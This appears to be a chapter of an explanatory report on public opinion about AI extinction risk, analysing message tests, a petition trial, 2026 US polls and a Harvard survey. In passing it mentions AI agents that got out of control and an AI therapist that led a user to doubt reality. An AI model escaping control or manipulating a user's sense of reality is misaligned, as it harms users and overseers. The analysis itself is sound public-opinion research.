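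If AI systems obey their owners, a few rich people may remain in charge. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not mean that humanity had lost control. Kulveit and co-authors expect even the owners to lose influence eventually, because an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would fall behind one who let the machines decide. This argument depends heavily on competition, since a single company or government without serious rivals could slow down and keep control.

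Their argument makes the everyday remedies look more relevant. Laws that slow the replacement of workers, or let a town refuse a data centre, preserve some of the influence that people would otherwise lose. But a job that exists only because the law requires it gives a worker little bargaining power, because an employer who doesn't need the work has no reason to fear a strike. The job also lasts only as long as legislators protect it.

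## What message tests and polls show

In an October 2025 survey of which messages would make people act, warnings of existential risk came last out of six themes. Campaigners who talk about jobs and children instead of extinction can cite this result. Eleven months later, 63% of Americans told another pollster that there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. The two results are compatible because believing that a risk exists is different from being moved to act by a warning about it.

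### Picking the best and worst of four

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 American adults short messages about AI to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The team came from the campaign agency Blue State, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to get the public involved in AI policy. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

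People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks. The researchers therefore used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, which forces a choice. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most compelling and the least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543 times

The simplest way to score a message is

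score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

If people picked a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 530 times, it would score (1,240 − 530) / 3,543, or about +0.20. A message about extinction picked as the most compelling 600 times and as the least compelling 1,310 times would score about −0.20. If people picked at random, every message would score about zero.

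In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had modest appeal. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest of all.

According to the summary of the study by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but the detailed results vary more. It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. These messages warn about what people might do with AI (the misuse path), and they did better than the warning about AI itself.

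MaxDiff ranks messages only against one another. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero and some theme has to come last, even if all six would work well. If a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 25, extinction would rank lower. It would also rank lower if the numbers were 3 and 2.5, so a campaigner couldn't learn from the ranking whether the messages would persuade many people or few. The test had no control group to show what people would have done without a message, and it measured choices on a screen rather than signatures.

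The ranking also depends on how well written each message was. One of the three mental health messages told a story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. It scored so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero, and without it the average would have been zero. The team kept the messages similar in length, but three sentences can't cover everything people might say about extinction.

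Trippenbach and colleagues also advocate the strategy that their result supports, and they wrote the messages they compared. Although this doesn't suggest that they rigged the test, it is a reason for someone else to repeat it.

### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a different kind of test in 2026. In a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, its director described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The lab planned to give different groups arguments about different harms, then measure what they intended to do and whether they would take a step such as signing a petition.

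*The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, a ZNetwork article by the lab's Cathy Rogers and two co-authors, describes the result. The trial tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, on 3,467 British adults. The environmental argument made people most willing to act. Jobs ranked much lower, although people mention them most when unprompted, and extinction came last.

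On the lab's index, the environmental argument scored 100 and the extinction argument 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index measures how the arguments compare, not how many people each one persuades. If zero means no effect, the scores would be the same whether the two arguments raised willingness to act by 7 points and 1 point or by 35 points and 5 points.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, because people often say they will do things that they then don't do. It is still a very easy action for someone who is already filling in an online survey. The groups were also fairly small. If the lab divided its sample evenly, about 315 people read each argument, and if a quarter of each group signed, chance alone could produce a gap between two groups of up to

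1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 315) ≈ 6.8 percentage points

Arguments ranked next to each other could therefore easily swap places if the trial were repeated, though the first and last are less likely to do so.

Extinction came last in both tests, despite their different countries and methods, so this is their best-supported result. Jobs came first in the American test but not in the British one, and one reason may be that the American test didn't include an environmental message, which came first in Britain. Americans and Britons may also differ, and one test used one-line messages while the other used arguments long enough to think about.

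The lab found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. However, the lab could randomly assign what people read but not how they felt, so people who were angry with technology companies before the trial may have been readier to sign whatever they read. If anger does cause people to act, a warning needs to give them someone to be angry with. A data centre has an owner and a council that approved it, whereas a general warning about superintelligence may not name anyone. Jacob Coxon's resignation thread was an exception, because he accused two companies.

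Like the American team, the lab has interests readers should know about. Its Manifund proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. According to ZNetwork, that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups that organise around data centres and AI, and Rogers and her co-authors use the trial to urge other climate funders to do the same. But the lab also meant its findings to help AI safety campaigners, for whom extinction's last place was unwelcome news.

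### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The poll began five days after Coxon's thread and one day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, so respondents answered during the biggest wave of extinction warnings so far. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

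Other pollsters asked about AI over the following weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the most topics, including people's views on safety rules and company leaders. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC on the pace of development.

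| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate, 22% very small or none |
| Politico/Public First | Whether to pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | Whether the risks of AI are very serious | Yes: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
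| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so or not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which is more concerning | 52% people using AI to harm humanity, 33% autonomous AI agents harming it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
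| AP-NORC, 8 October | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast |

Headlines made some of these answers sound more emotional than they were. Landymore's calls the majority "terrified", and Common Dreams reported the same 63% under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But Public First had asked people how large the risk was, and someone can call a risk moderate without being afraid of it.

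The wording matters in the other polls too. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. A person who put the chance at only 1% could reasonably say yes and be somewhat concerned.

Support for stopping AI development depended heavily on the options offered. Public First offered a pause or continued development, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continued development may want something in between, which would fit the CBS News result. Public First's question also described today's AI as "good enough", which gave people another reason to choose the pause.

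Quinnipiac's comparison of two dangers is the closest these polls come to separating the premises of the existential-risk argument. Americans chose misuse over autonomous agents by 19 points, even though the news that month was full of agents that had got out of control. Still, 33% chose autonomous agents, a large minority for a danger that many people used to consider science fiction.

Americans were much less divided over rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. An earlier Gallup poll, in 2025, found 80% in favour of rules for safety and data security when asked a similar question. The Quinnipiac question mentions slower development as a drawback, but not the drawback Donald Trump usually cites, which is losing America's lead over China. Some of the 86% might change their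 minds if a pollster mentioned China, though others might not believe that safety standards would make the country lose its lead.

Trump's voters provide a partial test, because he had publicly dismissed the danger. In the Politico poll, 60% of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Slightly more Trump voters favoured a pause (44%) than continued development (40%), though the gap could be due to chance. Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, as Landymore reports.

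The parties differed more in the YouGov poll, where Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. This may be partly because "the risks of AI" covers jobs, privacy and energy as well as extinction, and partly because "very serious" counts only people who feel strongly, while "at least moderate" also includes people who feel only mildly.

The public also separates the warning from the people who give it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of the people in the Politico poll thought that leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, and only 26% took the warnings for marketing. These views are compatible, because a person who thinks executives are reckless can easily believe that they would build something they consider deadly.

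### How much did September change?

Most of these polls can't show whether the September warnings changed anyone's mind, because pollsters asked the questions only once. The few comparisons with earlier polls give mixed results.

Belief in the danger was common long before Coxon resigned. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from that July in which 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Neither question is worded like Politico's, so the difference between 61% and 63% doesn't show that opinion changed. But the two 2023 results make it unlikely that a majority formed only in September 2026.

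YouGov describes concern as rising quickly. Quinnipiac found little change between March and September on a question it asked both times. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected the reverse. Both findings may be right, because people can become more worried about what AI might eventually do to the world without changing how they feel about the AI they use every day.

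Figures for concern about losing control of AI are particularly unreliable. Trippenbach and colleagues say this concern has held steady at around 60%, but they compare a British government survey from 2023 with Seismic's own from 2025. Others cite Seismic as showing a fall from 67% to 36% over two years. The two claims can't both be true of the same question, and surveys that ask different questions in different countries can't establish a trend. Neither claim is therefore good evidence of whether extinction warnings have worked.

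### Belief, worry, salience and action

The polls and message tests measured four things that people often treat as one. Belief is how likely someone thinks an outcome is. Worry is how much it troubles them. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems they care about. Willingness to act is whether they would give time, money or a vote because of it.

People can worry about a risk without thinking it is large. More Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival (73%) than told Public First that the risk was at least moderate (63%). The pollsters used different samples and questions, but the pattern makes sense, since even a small chance of everyone dying is a reason for concern. People can also believe something bad will happen without worrying about it much, as most do with their own deaths.

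An opinion that nearly everyone holds can also have little political effect if people give it little weight when they vote. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a Connecticut school in December 2012, polls found that about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. In April 2013, a bill to extend the checks got 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. Many of the bill's opponents would choose a senator based on that issue alone, but most of its supporters would not. The 86% support for AI safety standards could have similarly little effect.

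The autumn polls mostly covered AI alone, so they are weak evidence of how much people care about it compared with other issues. Internet searches are a rough substitute. Trippenbach and colleagues studied worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" jumped when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall, and the British government's AI safety summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the Raines sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. The researchers warn that searches are volatile and follow the news. A search also shows only curiosity, so it is weaker evidence of concern than a petition signature.

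People may also fail to act because they see no point. Somebody who thinks AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity might reasonably doubt that their signature would lower it to 19%. Local campaigns offer a better chance of success. In 2021 Meta planned a large data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people. According to ZNetwork, the council approved it in December, voters then gave a majority to a local party that opposed it, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of some of the land. Meta gave up in July 2022. Residents could see which vote mattered and whom to remove from office, but no single council has the power to stop superintelligence from being built.

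If this explanation is right, extinction messages do badly partly because they don't give people anything useful to do, and a message that did might rank higher. Neither study was designed to test this, since both compared harms. A better experiment would pair the same warning with different requests, such as signing a general petition or calling a senator just before a vote on a particular bill.

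Polls measure what people already think, whereas the British trial measured what they were willing to do after reading a message. A message can have a small effect because its argument is unpersuasive, or because the people it could persuade had already heard it. Someone who has worried about extinction since 2023 learns little from another paragraph about it, but may never have thought about how much water a data centre uses. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential threats made people take those threats more seriously, so such messages can change beliefs even if they rank last at prompting action.

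Both tests also predate the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach and Coxon's thread, which made extinction front-page news. The danger may seem less abstract now than when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test, though stealing a dataset is far less serious than human extinction. Testing the same 18 messages again would be a cheap way to find out.

### An hour with the argument

A message test shows people a sentence or a short text, which leaves little room for the premises that make the existential-risk argument persuasive or not. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard the argument at length. Nate Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human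 writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%, and 89 people completed both surveys.

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

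| How much people had heard before | Number | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved the most. Kestin and Soares calculate that their result is 512 times as likely if people tended to move up as it would be if up and down were equally likely. The figure is easy to check. Nine newcomers changed their answer and all nine went up, which is like tossing a fair coin nine times and getting only heads:

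2⁹ = 512

This is strong evidence that the answers rose for some reason other than chance, but not that they rose because the argument was good. Politeness towards the speaker would also have raised them, even in an anonymous survey, and no second audience heard a talk against the argument. For the experts, the corresponding ratio is only 4 to 1, because just two of them changed their minds.

The audience was also unusual. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and before Soares spoke, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey, though the researchers' question did not assume unimpeded development. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024,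 only about 40% agreed. Another 40 people at the event answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. Soares also co-authored the study of his own talk, though the paper states most of these limits.

The Harvard survey shows that people who know little about the argument can take it more seriously after an hour-long session that includes objections, at least if they were interested enough to come. A MaxDiff test of one-line messages could not detect this. Kestin and Soares asked attendees about probability, confidence and priorities, but not whether they intended to do anything about the risk.
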